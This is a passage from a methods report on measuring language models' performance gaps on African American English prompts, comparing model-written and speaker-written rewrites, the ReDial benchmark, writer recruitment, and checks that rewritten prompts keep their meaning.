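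Models exaggerate some dialect features, as critics often complain, but underuse others. Llama 3 used *ain't* in its tweets more than three times as often as people did, but it used habitual *be* a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote *AAVENUE*'s prompts, used habitual *be* twice as often as people in tweets. In interviews, it used habitual *be* about a third as often as people and almost never used *ain't*. A tester therefore can't correct for a model's habits by assuming that it always uses too much dialect or too little.

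The models also put the features in different places than real speakers did. In the real interviews, "everybody" was one of the subjects speakers most often used with habitual *be*, but none of the three models ever used it that way. These differences would be hard to notice in a single sentence.

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten of the interviews each model generated. The characters often came from single-parent homes in poor and violent neighbourhoods, and escaped through basketball or the army. The tone was positive, more so than in the real interviews, which made the stories melodramatic. The tweets mostly avoided such themes. The themes in the interviews fit the 2024 study *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, which Dunlap and McCoy cite as finding that models tend to produce stereotyped language when asked for minority dialects.

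Both studies are weaker evidence about rewrites than about free writing. A model rewriting a question about remote procedure calls is unlikely to add a basketball career, and the SAE text limits where a double negative can go. Stereotypes can still affect word choice. In the computing question, "It cannot call procedures" became "It can't holler at procedures", which would be odd wording for an exam in any dialect.

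### Who preferred the model's rewrites

Several papers report that raters strongly prefer model-written dialect to older methods. It matters who the raters were, and what they compared.

| Work | Comparison | Who chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AAVENUE* | GPT-4o-mini against the rules of *VALUE*, in AAE | Five language models | Model rewrites preferred in most comparisons |
| *EnDive* | GPT-4o against the rules of Multi-VALUE, in AAE and other dialects | Three language models | GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the AAE rewrites at least 89% of the time on every test |
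| Zhou and colleagues | Two model-based methods, in AAE | Twelve AAE speakers | New method preferred 74% to 79% of the time |
| *DialectLLM* | Two model-based methods, in six national varieties | Three native speakers per variety | *DialectLLM* preferred 98.8% of the time |

AAE speakers did not choose between a model's rewrite and a rule-based one in any of these studies. *DialectLLM* had a 98.8% win rate against *Trans-EnV*, but that comparison did not include rule-based rewrites or AAE.

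Language models' preferences are poor evidence of how good a dialect rewrite is. Oh and colleagues decided against using models as judges because models know too little about dialects. The team tested 17 models on identifying the dialect of a conversation and choosing a suitable reply. The best model got about 70% right, and none averaged as high as 40% on Canadian English.

Some of the comparisons in *AAVENUE* also used very few pairs. For the reading passages in one test, MultiRC, every percentage is a multiple of one seventh, so the judges may have seen only seven pairs.

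AAE speakers rated the rewrites in *AAVENUE* and *EnDive* without seeing rule-based versions for comparison. Ten speakers from New York gave *AAVENUE*'s rewrites between 7.02 and 7.27 out of 10, depending on the test. Speakers gave *EnDive*'s AAE an average of 6.28 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality alike. These good scores, together with Zhou and colleagues' results, suggest that current methods can produce AAE that many speakers find acceptable. But nobody knows how the same raters would have scored a sentence written by another AAE speaker. Mixing some unlabelled rewrites by speakers into the sample would provide a reference point with little extra effort.

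Some evidence for model-written dialect also doesn't depend on people's preferences. Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on *DialectLLM*'s conversations and had it identify dialects in text by real people from the International Corpus of English. Its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, so the synthetic conversations must contain some of the features that distinguish the real dialects. The test again covered national varieties, not AAE, and the team had first removed texts without any dialect markers.

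### Why sounding natural is not enough

A set of rewrites could give the wrong dialect gap even if AAE speakers approved of every one, because speakers judge whether someone might say a sentence, and the gap depends on which sentences a model gets wrong. For example, a generator that never uses the wording that Lin and colleagues tied to GPT-4o's losses on ReDial could produce natural prompts and still miss those failures.

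Raters who see one sentence at a time also can't notice that a whole set is unusual. Any one of Llama 3's tweets with *ain't* may be fine, but there are more than three times as many as there should be, which raters would only discover by counting. The set will exaggerate the gap for a tested model that has trouble with *ain't* and hide it for one that has trouble with habitual *be*.

Results differed widely between two rewritten sets of MMLU questions. On the AAE version in Lee and colleagues' *Trans-EnV*, the gaps of six models ranged from minus 1.1 to 1.8 points. On Zhou and colleagues' version, GPT-4 Turbo lost 10.7 points. Both teams had checked their methods and found them satisfactory. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 for the rewriting, and in their check, 23 of 25 Gemma 2 sentences followed the guidelines and kept their meaning.

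No model took both tests, so the models may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than GPT-4 Turbo on the SAE questions, lost only 1.2 points on *Trans-EnV*'s version. The rewrites are also very different. *Trans-EnV* makes about two grammatical changes per question and checks the meaning after each, while Zhou and colleagues' model could reword the whole question and its answer options. Asking which rewrite sounds better can't settle which result is closer to the gap on AAE speakers' own wording.

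One result in *EnDive* looks more like the effect of damaged questions than of dialect. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which noun a pronoun refers to, and guessing gets about half the answers right. When told to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88% in SAE but only 50% to 54% in all five dialects. It would be odd if Indian English and AAE both reduced a strong model to guessing. A rewrite that is free to rephrase can easily drop the pronoun or one of the nouns, which leaves the question without an answer. Some questions must still have been answerable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% in Jamaican English. No one could have predicted such a result from the faithfulness ratings, which were high and came from a sample of 120 rewrites.

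### When the writer also takes the test

In *AAVENUE*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the AAE prompts, helped judge them against the rule-based ones, and was then tested on them. GPT-4o had the same three roles in *EnDive*. This is circular. A model presumably writes the kind of AAE that was common in its training data, and it may also find that kind easier to process. If so, its performance gap will be smaller on its own prompts than on prompts by AAE speakers. The same may be true of related models, because models from one company often share training data.

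The judging in *AAVENUE* hints at such favouritism. With the MultiRC passages excluded, GPT-4o-mini chose its own rewrites over the rule-based ones 82% of the time on average, and GPT-4o chose them 83% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose them only 61% of the time. But the pattern isn't consistent, because another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose them 76% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

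The test scores don't show that GPT-4o-mini gained an advantage from writing the prompts. Its gap averaged 4.4 points over the five tests, the second largest of the five models. This doesn't rule out circularity, because its gap might have been larger, say 8 points, on AAE from another source. Its gap on its own prompts depends on how hard those prompts are, how well it handles AAE in general, and how much it benefits from having written them.

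Writing dialect and answering questions in it also seem to be partly separate skills. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained three families of models on 18 varieties of English and found that the last stage of training, which used preferences between texts, changed how the models wrote dialect in ways that test scores didn't capture. A model that writes poor AAE may therefore still read it well, so testers have to measure whether the writer has an advantage and how large it is.

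Doing so requires at least two generators. Models A and B each rewrite the same SAE prompts, and then both models answer both sets of rewrites. The figures below are invented.

| | Gap of model A | Gap of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts rewritten by A | 3 points | 9 points |
| Prompts rewritten by B | 8 points | 6 points |

A tester who had only the first row would conclude that A handles AAE much better than B. With only the second row, B would look better. Each model does best on its own prompts, A by 5 points and B by 3. The average of the two is the *home advantage*. Writing *g*(A, B) for the gap of model B on prompts rewritten by A, it comes to

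home advantage = [*g*(A, B) + *g*(B, A) − *g*(A, A) − *g*(B, B)] / 2

which is (9 + 8 − 3 − 6) / 2 = 4 points here. If A's prompts are harder for everyone, that raises one term with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The same happens if model B is worse at AAE in general. A result near zero means that neither model gains from having written the prompts, although both generators could still miss the same real failures.

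With 1,000 prompts and accuracy around 75%, chance alone could shift the result by almost 3 points in either direction, though usually by less, because all four scores come from the same source prompts. Detecting a home advantage of 1 point would take several thousand prompts. A tester who filters out one generator's rewrite of a prompt should also drop the other's, so that both rows contain the same questions.

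Testers should choose models from different companies for A and B, and add another model from each one's family to see whether the advantage extends to it. It isn't always obvious which models are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Lee and colleagues tested, is a Llama model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model, so it might have an advantage on prompts from either family.

A simpler precaution is to avoid testing the model that wrote the rewrites. Lee and colleagues left out Gemma 2, which wrote theirs, but they did test Llama 3.3, which had checked the meanings. This precaution doesn't exclude related models, though, and the prompts still reflect only one model's version of AAE. Adding a row of speaker rewrites to the table addresses both problems. If a model's gap is 3 points on its own prompts, 9 on another model's and 10 on the speakers', its own prompts understate how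 much trouble it has with the dialect.

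## Having dialect speakers write the prompts

A tester who needs prompts rewritten by AAE speakers can start with ReDial. Lin and colleagues took its SAE prompts from seven benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers.

| Kind of task | Benchmark | Pairs | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | HumanEval | 164 | Write a Python function from a description and examples |
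| Algorithm | MBPP | 150 | Write a short Python function that passes given tests |
| Logic | LogicBench | 200 | Decide what follows from a short description |
| Logic | Folio | 162 | Say whether a statement must be true, must be false or could be either |
| Math | GSM8K | 150 | Solve a word problem with several steps |
| Math | SVAMP | 150 | Solve a short elementary-school word problem |
| Integrated reasoning | AsyncHow | 240 | Find the shortest time in which a plan can be finished |

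AsyncHow is probably the least familiar of these, and it has a large effect on the results. In one of its problems, someone wants to go fishing for the first time. They have to drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare fishing poles (30), buy a pole (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). The problem specifies which steps must come before others and assumes infinite resources, so the person can buy the pole and bait at the same time, and the shortest total time is 80 minutes instead of 85. Lin and colleagues call this integrated reasoning because the model has to understand the constraints, find the possible orders and add up the times.

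Before the rewriting began, the team corrected imprecise descriptions in HumanEval. They also gave every Python function the same name, because a model might otherwise recognise a problem and recall its solution.

### What the writers could change

A data vendor recruited 13 people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers. Those with a background in computer science rewrote the programming tasks.

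Under the guidelines, writers were to use wording that would sound natural to speakers of their dialect and keep the prompt's intention. They had to leave numbers, units, equations and proper names unchanged, as well as the function names, data types and worked examples in the programming tasks. They were also to leave anything they weren't sure about. They could reword everything else, including the instructions to the model. In the fishing problem, "Step 1 must precede step 2" became "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2".

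This freedom lets speakers use wording that a rule wouldn't produce. One SAE prompt begins "Write a function", and the AAE version has "here you gonna write a function". A rule that replaces "will" with "gonna" would leave the original unchanged. GPT-4o sometimes treated this kind of phrase as a general statement about the future and didn't give the function the required name.

The freedom can also make a prompt easier. In the AAE version of the same programming task, the writer kept both worked examples but added a comment after each. After the first, the writer explains that the result is False because no two numbers are close enough together, which readers of the SAE version have to work out themselves.

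Lin and colleagues told the writers not to use AI tools, and their website blocked copying and pasting. The editing box already contained the SAE text, so changing a few words took less effort than retyping the prompt into a chatbot. These precautions were sensible because a writer who secretly used a chatbot would be supplying language-model rewrites, which cost much less to generate directly.

However, people who edit a text tend to keep its structure. In the AAE version of the fishing problem, the writer reworded the six steps and six constraints one at a time and kept them in the same order. Someone explaining the plan from scratch might have put several constraints into one sentence. ReDial is therefore better evidence of how AAE speakers word a sentence than of how they organise a request.

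A second AAE speaker read each rewrite and edited anything unnatural. People who don't speak AAE then checked that the essential information was still there. Next, GPT-4o was used three times to check whether the AAE version was a valid paraphrase. If all three results were negative, a person looked at the prompt again. Faulty prompts went back to the AAE speakers until everything had passed. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, which makes its use here slightly awkward, but it couldn't reject a prompt on its own. These checks make changes of meaning less likely but don't rule them out.

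### Scores from late 2024

Between September and December 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on both halves of ReDial. Every model scored lower in AAE, and the average score fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Chance could plausibly explain the difference for only one model, Meta's small Llama 3 8B.

The table shows the three strongest models, with a second column for GPT-4o with an added instruction to reason step by step. The lower rows give the net number of pairs lost in AAE, so a negative number means the model did better in AAE.

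| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, step by step | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in SAE | 83.2% | 82.6% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| Score in AAE | 71.6% | 78.4% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| Net loss, algorithm (314 pairs) | 9 | 3 | −2 | −11 |
| Net loss, logic (362 pairs) | 18 | 16 | 23 | 27 |
| Net loss, math (300 pairs) | 1 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Net loss, integrated (240 pairs) | 113 | 24 | 4 | 39 |
| Net loss, all 1,216 pairs | 141 | 52 | 32 | 67 |

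The losses by task are calculated from the scores on each benchmark. The paper's summary tables appear to have the math and logic headings swapped.

Logic is the only kind of task with a clear loss in all four columns, between 4 and 8 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost almost nothing on the planning problems but 23 pairs on logic. Claude did better in AAE on the programming tasks, mostly because its HumanEval score was 84.8% in AAE and 78.7% in SAE. Explanations like the one the writer added to the worked examples may have helped.

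### Why GPT-4o lost so many planning problems

GPT-4o scored 78.3% on the planning problems in SAE and 31.2% in AAE. With an added instruction to reason step by step, the scores were 76.2% and 66.2%, and GPT-4o got 84 more of the AAE problems right than before. On the other 976 pairs, it gave 28 fewer correct answers in AAE than in SAE, with or without the instruction.

Lin and colleagues attribute the errors on these problems to phonetic spelling, colloquial connecting words and unusual word order, which they think make it harder for models to work out which steps can overlap. But GPT-4o got two thirds of the same AAE problems right when it reasoned step by step, so it must have been able to interpret the wording of most of them.

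The reworded instructions may also have changed how GPT-4o answered. In the fishing problem, the SAE instruction to "encode the final answer" between two markers becomes "Wrap that answer up" in the AAE version. GPT-4o may have worked through the SAE problems without being told to and answered the AAE ones straight away. Comparing the lengths of its SAE and AAE answers to this set of problems would be a quick check.

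A result in the other direction makes this more plausible. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0% on the SAE half of GSM8K and 92.0% on the AAE half. AAE seems unlikely to make arithmetic 24 points easier. With a prompt to reason step by step, the model's SAE score rose to 86.7%, while its AAE score stayed about the same, at 92.7%. Perhaps the AAE instructions had already led the model to show its working.

If so, part of ReDial's gap comes from a few lines of instructions that recur, in different wordings, across hundreds of prompts. That would still be a failing, since a user's phrasing shouldn't decide whether a model reasons before it answers. But it would be easier to fix than misunderstanding the problem. A tester can separate the two by testing four versions of each prompt, one for each combination of SAE or AAE instructions with an SAE or AAE problem.

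Lin and colleagues also tried telling models to rephrase the prompt in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both the AAE and SAE prompts, but the AAE scores remained below the SAE scores without rephrasing. The answers also tended to be longer, so an AAE speaker charged by the word would pay more.

### Results on newer models

The models in the table are now about two years old. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) ran a modified version of ReDial on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Mini, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. SAE scores were higher than AAE scores in every model family and at every size. Yang tested the models with and without step-by-step reasoning, using about 300 prompts for each kind of task.

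In a further experiment on nine small open models (1 to 12 billion parameters), AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average. This is less than half the average gap in 2024, but that may not mean models have improved. Yang had reformatted the prompts, reworded the instructions and checked the answers again, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap even if the models were no better. Running one of the 2024 models on both versions of ReDial would show how much these changes affect the gap.

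### What 13 writers can represent

Lin and colleagues had only one person rewrite each prompt, but they argue that this matters less because they spread the work over 13 people. In their example, four writers who each rewrite a different 400 prompts provide about as much variety as four writers who all rewrite the same 400.

The variety may be similar, but only the second design can separate the writer's effect from the prompt's. If a model does badly on one person's 400 prompts in the first design, the cause could be hard prompts or that person's wording. In ReDial, the choice of writer depended on the task in at least one case, because people with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. Lin and colleagues don't report how many people rewrote the planning problems. If only two or three did, GPT-4o's 113 lost pairs may reflect those people's habits.

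Having few writers also makes the results less certain than 1,216 pairs would suggest. The usual significance test treats each pair as independent, but prompts by the same person share that person's spelling and favourite phrases. A standard correction gives the number of independent pairs that would carry the same information:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *m* is the number of pairs per writer, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between writers. Nobody has published *ρ* for ReDial. If it were 5%, 1,216 pairs from 13 writers (about 94 each) would give only as much information as about 216 independent pairs. The same number of pairs from 60 writers (about 20 each) would give as much as about 620.

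Eleven of the writers gave details about themselves. They were aged 23 to 35, nine were men, and all had a university degree. ReDial may therefore be a poor test of how models handle the wording of teenagers or older women. University graduates have also had a lot of practice writing SAE, which may affect how they write AAE.

Lin and colleagues did not test whether the writers spoke AAE, because AAE has no sharp boundary and a grammar quiz like the one for the Multi-VALUE judges would favour speakers whose grammar matches the textbook. They acknowledge that they didn't fully control how the vendor recruited people. Without a test, someone who knows AAE mainly from music and social media could take part. The second speaker's review would catch some of that person's mistakes, but the reviewers came from the same untested pool.

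### Dialect on request

Someone who is paid to write in a dialect may use more of its features than they usually do. ReDial's guidelines could encourage this by saying that a rewrite should "accurately reflect the features of their dialects". In three of the paper's four sample pairs, the AAE version opens with "Aight" or "Bet". The AAE version of the problem about John's school trip has *been*, *done*, *gon'* and *be* within three sentences.

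By comparison, De Timmerman and colleagues found habitual *be* in 14 of their 500 turns of recorded conversation and multiple negation in 12. Only 22 of the 100 stretches contained more than one of their five features. The speakers knew their interviewers well, so shyness is unlikely to explain the low numbers.

The comparison doesn't prove that the dialect in ReDial is exaggerated. Lin and colleagues may have picked their samples because the dialect in them is easy to see, and people may type differently from how they talk. Counting the same features in all 1,216 rewrites would give a firmer answer. Comparing each writer's rewrites with messages they had sent to friends would be better still.

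If the writers exaggerated, ReDial probably overstates the gap, because models in Lin and colleagues' rule-based test generally lost more accuracy as the density of AAE features rose. The SAE text in the editing box could make ReDial understate the gap, because it kept the writers close to the original structure. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

### Starting from AAE, and sets that only look speaker-written

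Dialect speakers can also rewrite dialect texts into the standard variety. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Deas, Grieser and colleagues collected AAE from tweets, Reddit posts and comments, hip-hop lyrics, recorded interviews and focus groups about grief in Harlem. Four AAE speakers aged 20 to 28, two of them linguistics students, then wrote an SAE version of each text. They were to keep the meaning and tone, leave profanity in and avoid unnecessary changes. They could mark a text "Not Interpretable" if it had no reasonable SAE version. This left 346 pairs, about 16 words long on average.

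Nobody wrote the AAE in these pairs for a test, so it can't have been exaggerated for one. Even so, dialect features are more common in the set than in its sources, because the team deliberately favoured texts that matched patterns such as *ain't* or a missing form of *to be*. The set also includes lyrics, which are a kind of performance.

Deas and colleagues measured how far the writers agreed by giving some texts to more than one of them and comparing the results letter by letter. Agreement was 0.80, where 1 means identical versions and 0 means no more similarity than chance. High agreement is easier to reach when rewriting into SAE, though, because SAE has a more settled spelling and the guidelines discouraged unnecessary changes. ReDial has no comparable figure because only one person rewrote each prompt.

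The speakers still made mistakes. One turned "Moms always buyin groceries like they preparing for a nuclear winter" into a sentence about "Mam", and the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for meaning.

The set's main drawback is that its texts aren't questions with correct answers, so it can't be used to measure a dialect gap as ReDial does. Deas and colleagues instead had models translate between the two varieties and asked AAE speakers to rate the results. GPT-4's SAE translations scored 3.96 out of 5 for meaning, while human translations scored 4.53. GPT-4 mistranslated "It used to be broken controllers", which means there used to be broken controllers, as "It used to be that controllers would break".

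Other sets need checking before anyone counts them as speaker-written. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested questions in AAE and West African Pidgin English. An online dialect converter produced the AAE, and a machine translation model produced the Pidgin. A speaker only reviewed the results. The set therefore belongs with the synthetic prompts, although the review may have removed the worst sentences.

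Its results are also weak evidence about AAE. The team converted 1,000 questions but scored three chatbots on only 100 of them. Gemini made 45 errors in SAE and 48 in AAE, ChatGPT made 54 and 57, and Grok made 56 and 55. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test of 100 questions would rarely detect a gap of 3 points. The chatbots made more errors in Pidgin, with 53, 64 and 69. One model mistook the Pidgin interjection "Chai" for the name of a scientist.

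The table shows who wrote each half of the pairs.

| Set | AAE side | SAE side | Pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial | 13 AAE speakers, editing the SAE | Existing benchmarks | 1,216 | Yes |
| Deas and colleagues | People talking, posting or writing lyrics | Four AAE speakers | 346 | No |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Twitter users | A language model | 17,479 | No |
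| Coggins and colleagues | An online converter, with a speaker's review | An existing benchmark | 1,000, of which 100 scored | Yes |

Only ReDial has both prompts rewritten in AAE by its speakers and answers that a program can mark. A tester interested in other requests, such as questions about benefits or medicines, will probably have to commission new rewrites.

### Recruiting, instructing and paying writers

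Recruiting more writers is usually better than asking each writer for more prompts. The tester should assign prompts at random, so that no one person writes most of a task, and store an anonymous writer code with each prompt. Lin and colleagues did not make their writers disclose personal details, which is reasonable, but a voluntary question about region and age range would help. Recruiting outside universities would help too. Having three people rewrite the same 100 prompts would show how much the gap depends on who writes them.

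A short conversation with another AAE speaker is probably a better check on a writer's background than a grammar quiz. The tester could also ask the writer for a few ordinary messages, with private details removed, and compare how often dialect features occur in those messages and in the writer's rewrites.

ReDial's list of things that must not change is a good model for the instructions to writers. Its request that writers reflect the dialect's features is riskier. Writers could instead imagine typing the question to a chatbot on their own phone, and the guidelines should say that a rewrite with few or no changes is fine. Writers also need a way to reject a prompt that nobody they know would ask, similar to the "Not Interpretable" option that Deas and colleagues offered. Any parts of the prompt that specify the answer's format are best left in SAE or tested separately.

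It's harder to say whether writers should see the SAE text while they write. Without it, they would rely less on its structure but might forget a number or a condition. A compromise is to let them read the problem, then replace it with a list of the facts they must include. Trying both methods on 50 prompts would show whether the wording becomes freer and how many more mistakes the writers make. The tester should also keep the first draft of each rewrite, because a reviewer's edits may make it more conventional.

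Lin and colleagues paid an hourly rate above the US federal minimum wage, which was $7.25 in 2024, and Deas and colleagues paid between $18 and $27 an hour. Hourly pay suits this work better than payment per prompt, which rewards people for making a few quick spelling changes. Reviewers need paid time too. If a rewrite takes ten minutes and a second speaker's check takes five, a set the size of ReDial needs about 300 hours of work, or roughly $7,600 at $25 an hour. Programming problems would cost more, since fewer people can rewrite them safely. For the same money, a tester could have three people rewrite each of 400 prompts, have every version checked, and find out how much the writers differ.

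## Checking that the rewritten prompt asks for the same thing

A rewrite can sound natural and still have a different answer from the original. This seems to be true of one of ReDial's math problems, about a man who sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. In the AAE version, he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. GPT-4o interpreted this as 15 more than on Saturday, found that it contradicted the 4-box difference, and got stuck.

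Lin and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure, but GPT-4o's reading is the most literal one, because the same sentence compares Sunday's gingerbread sales with Saturday's. The problem works only if "15 more" means "another 15", which gives 15 boxes on Sunday and 11 on Saturday. If the SAE version has "15 boxes", adding "more" made the problem ambiguous, and ReDial's checkers missed it.

Checking whether a rewrite is good AAE, or whether it looks like the original, often won't reveal that it asks for something different. Someone who speaks the dialect has to work out the answer from the rewrite without seeing the original.

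### What fixes the answer

Before anyone rewrites a prompt, the tester should list the facts its answer depends on. The table lists those facts for the problem about John's school trip.

| What fixes the answer | In John's problem | A change that would break the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Half the cost, $50, $300 | "Half" becomes "most" |
| Negation, and words like *all* and *some* | The school has agreed to pay | The school hasn't agreed to pay |
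| Time | John has $50 now | John usually has $50 |
| Reference | Half of the trip's cost | Half of John's savings |
| Output format | A number between two markers | A number without the markers |

A rewrite can change which people a prompt refers to. In AAE, "Sue nem" means Sue and the others, according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS Online), a reference work by linguists. Replacing "Sue" with "Sue nem" in a problem about splitting a bill would add at least one person to the group.

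The list also shows which differences don't matter. For example, "John been raisin' money" suggests that he started some time ago and "John is raising money" doesn't, but he is 100 dollars short in both versions.

### Answering the rewrite blind

The check itself has four steps:

1. An AAE speaker who hasn't seen the original, its answer or the list answers the rewrite. They also write down the facts they used and anything that could mean two things.
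2. The tester compares the answer and the facts with the list.
3. If anything differs, two people, at least one of them an AAE speaker, look at both versions. They decide whether the reader slipped, the rewrite changed the request, or the original was already faulty.
4. They either repair the rewrite and give it to a new reader, or drop both halves of the pair.

The answer alone isn't enough, because a reader who guesses among three options will be right a third of the time, which can hide a changed premise. The facts also help with problems that are hard for people, since someone who gets the total time of a plan wrong may still have understood which steps come first. For programming tasks, readers can say what the function should return for a few inputs instead of writing code.

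Some readers will make mistakes whatever the wording. Giving the SAE originals to a comparable group shows how many to expect, as long as nobody sees both versions of the same problem. If 8% of answers to the originals and 9% of answers to the rewrites are wrong, most of the wrong answers to the rewrites are probably ordinary mistakes.

The tester should finish checking the prompts before running the models. Someone who already knows which AAE prompts a model failed may look for faults only in those prompts, and every pair they drop will make the measured gap smaller. At five minutes a prompt, one blind reading of a set the size of ReDial takes about 100 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $25 an hour.

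A last check is to read the text that reaches the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes software that changed the format of test questions, but another part of the program rebuilt the prompts and discarded the changes. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the format changes reached the model. If dialect rewrites were lost in the same way, the model would receive the original prompts, which would pass any test of meaning and produce a gap near zero.

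### AAE forms that can change the answer

Several AAE forms look like SAE but mean something else. In 2023, Deas and colleagues found that language models generally interpreted *ain't*, double negatives and habitual *be* correctly but had trouble with forms that look the same in both varieties. *Been* and *done* seem to be two such forms, although people who don't speak AAE can misread any of these five forms.

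The examples and meanings below come from the *Survey chapter*, with *done* spelled the ordinary way. The last column gives a possible misreading. Linguists write the stressed form of *been* as BIN.

| Form | AAE sentence | Meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | Sue be at the grocery store. | Sue is often at the grocery store. | Sue is there now. |
| Stressed *been*, for a state | Sue BIN at the grocery store. | Sue has been there for a long time. | Sue was there at some point. |
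| Stressed *been*, for an event | Sue BIN sung. | Sue sang a long time ago. | Sue has just sung. |
| Completive *done* | Sue done sung that song. | Sue has already sung that song. | Sue sang it long ago. |
| *Ain't* | He ain't leave. | He didn't leave. | He isn't leaving. |
| Negative concord | No game don't last all night. | No game lasts all night. | Every game lasts all night. |

**Habitual *be*.** A quick test for replacing "is" with "be" is whether the situation can recur. If a prompt asks where Sue is now, the answer is "Sue is at the grocery store", not "Sue be at the grocery store". "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is good AAE because it covers many churches, but a speaker wouldn't say it of a single pool, which never moves. The form can also describe what is generally true, without separate occasions. For example, APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* translates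 "Some of them be big" as "Generally, some of them are big".

Ordinary spelling doesn't show when *been* is stressed in African American English. Yu and Farinella's *Variability in the prosodic realization of remote past in African American English* gives the example "Lola BIN married", which means that Lola married long ago and is still married. Someone who reads "Lola been married" may take it as "Lola has been married", which suggests that the marriage may be over, and so answer "Is Lola married?" with "maybe not" instead of "yes". Few people would type the capitals, so a writer should add a time expression or avoid stressed *been* when the answer depends on it.

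The rule for *been* in *VALUE* causes a related problem. When a past-tense verb appears with a time expression such as "yesterday", the program inserts *done* or *been* with equal probability. Ziems and colleagues explain "He been ate" as "He ate a long time ago". But their rule could turn "I ate yesterday" into "I been ate yesterday", which would mean that the speaker ate both yesterday and a long time ago.

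**Completive *done*.** Published lists of features disagree about what this form means. *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, which used language models to simulate patients who speak AAE, describes *done* as a distant past tense. The *Survey chapter* translates it as "already", and "That horse done jump the fence" can mean that the horse has only just jumped. If a patient writes "I done took my pills" and asks whether to take another dose, an answer key based on the distant-past reading could mark an answer as correct even though it would lead the patient to take a double dose.

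*Ain't* can stand for "isn't", "hasn't" or "didn't", so "He ain't left" can mean either "He hasn't left" or "He didn't leave". If the prompt asks whether he is still here, the answer is yes under the first meaning but unclear under the second, which might only be about last Tuesday. Adding "yet" or "last Tuesday" to the sentence shows which meaning is intended.

**Negative concord** is the linguists' term for a double negative in which the negatives don't cancel out, as in AAE. The main danger is an SAE prompt in which they do cancel, because an AAE rewrite that leaves the sentence unchanged would reverse its meaning. In formal SAE, for example, "Nobody owes nothing" means that everybody owes something, while in AAE it means that nobody owes anything. Some testing tools produce such SAE sentences deliberately. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites test questions, can restate a sentence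 using a double negative that cancels out, which keeps the original meaning. A tester who combines this with an AAE rewrite needs to check the result carefully.

If a prompt negates two clauses separately, the rewrite should keep both negations. One of ReDial's source problems describes a club member, Bonnie, who may be neither engaged with school events nor a student at the school. The problem uses a separate "not" for each part, and a writer who drops the second because it seems to repeat the first would remove a condition.

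### The bears that "ain't considered wild"

One of Lin and colleagues' sample pairs shows that even a small change can matter. They don't discuss the pair's logic, so the analysis below is this report's own.

| | SAE version | AAE version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All bears in zoos are not wild. | All bears in zoos ain't considered wild. |
| Second premise | Some bears are in zoos. | There are some bears livin' in zoos. |
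| Statement to judge | Not all bears are wild. | Not every bear out there be wild. |

The model has to say whether the statement is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither, without using any common sense or knowledge of the world. In SAE, the answer is "necessarily true". At least one bear lives in a zoo, that bear isn't wild, and so not all bears are wild. Writing *Z* for "lives in a zoo" and *W* for "is wild", with *x* standing for any bear, the argument is:

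∀*x* (*Z*(*x*) → ¬*W*(*x*)), ∃*x* *Z*(*x*), therefore ∃*x* ¬*W*(*x*)

The first premise of the AAE version is about what people consider wild. If *C* means "people consider it wild", the premise becomes ∀*x* (*Z*(*x*) → ¬*C*(*x*)), and nothing in the prompt connects *C* with *W*. A bear could be wild even if nobody considers it wild. Under strict logic the answer is therefore "neither", but a model that gives this answer will be marked wrong against the answer key.

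The pair is worth repairing because careful readers could disagree about whether the original answer still holds. Many people would take "ain't considered wild" to mean "doesn't count as wild", which is reasonable in conversation and leaves the answer unchanged. But that reading assumes that bears are what people consider them to be, and the prompt rules out such outside assumptions.

The dialect grammar didn't cause the change in meaning. "All bears in zoos ain't wild" would have kept the meaning, and "considered" is no more AAE than SAE. The *be* in the statement to judge can have a general meaning, as in "Some of them be big". The first premise is ambiguous in both versions, since "all bears in zoos are not wild" can mean that none of them is wild or only that some aren't. This ambiguity doesn't matter here, because at least one bear isn't wild on either reading.

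A blind reader might still answer "necessarily true" from common sense, and the pair would pass if the tester compared only the answers. Comparing their lists of facts is more likely to reveal the problem, because the reader's list should have "zoo bears ain't considered wild" where the tester's has "zoo bears aren't wild".

### What the cheaper checks miss

The simplest *similarity scores* count the words that two texts share. In John's problem, the SAE phrase "which has decided to cover half the cost of the trip" becomes "and they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost". The AAE version keeps five of the 11 words. Replacing "half" with "all" in the SAE version would keep ten, but John would then need no more money. A tester who required at least seven shared words would reject the AAE version, even though it keeps the meaning, and accept the SAE version that changes it.

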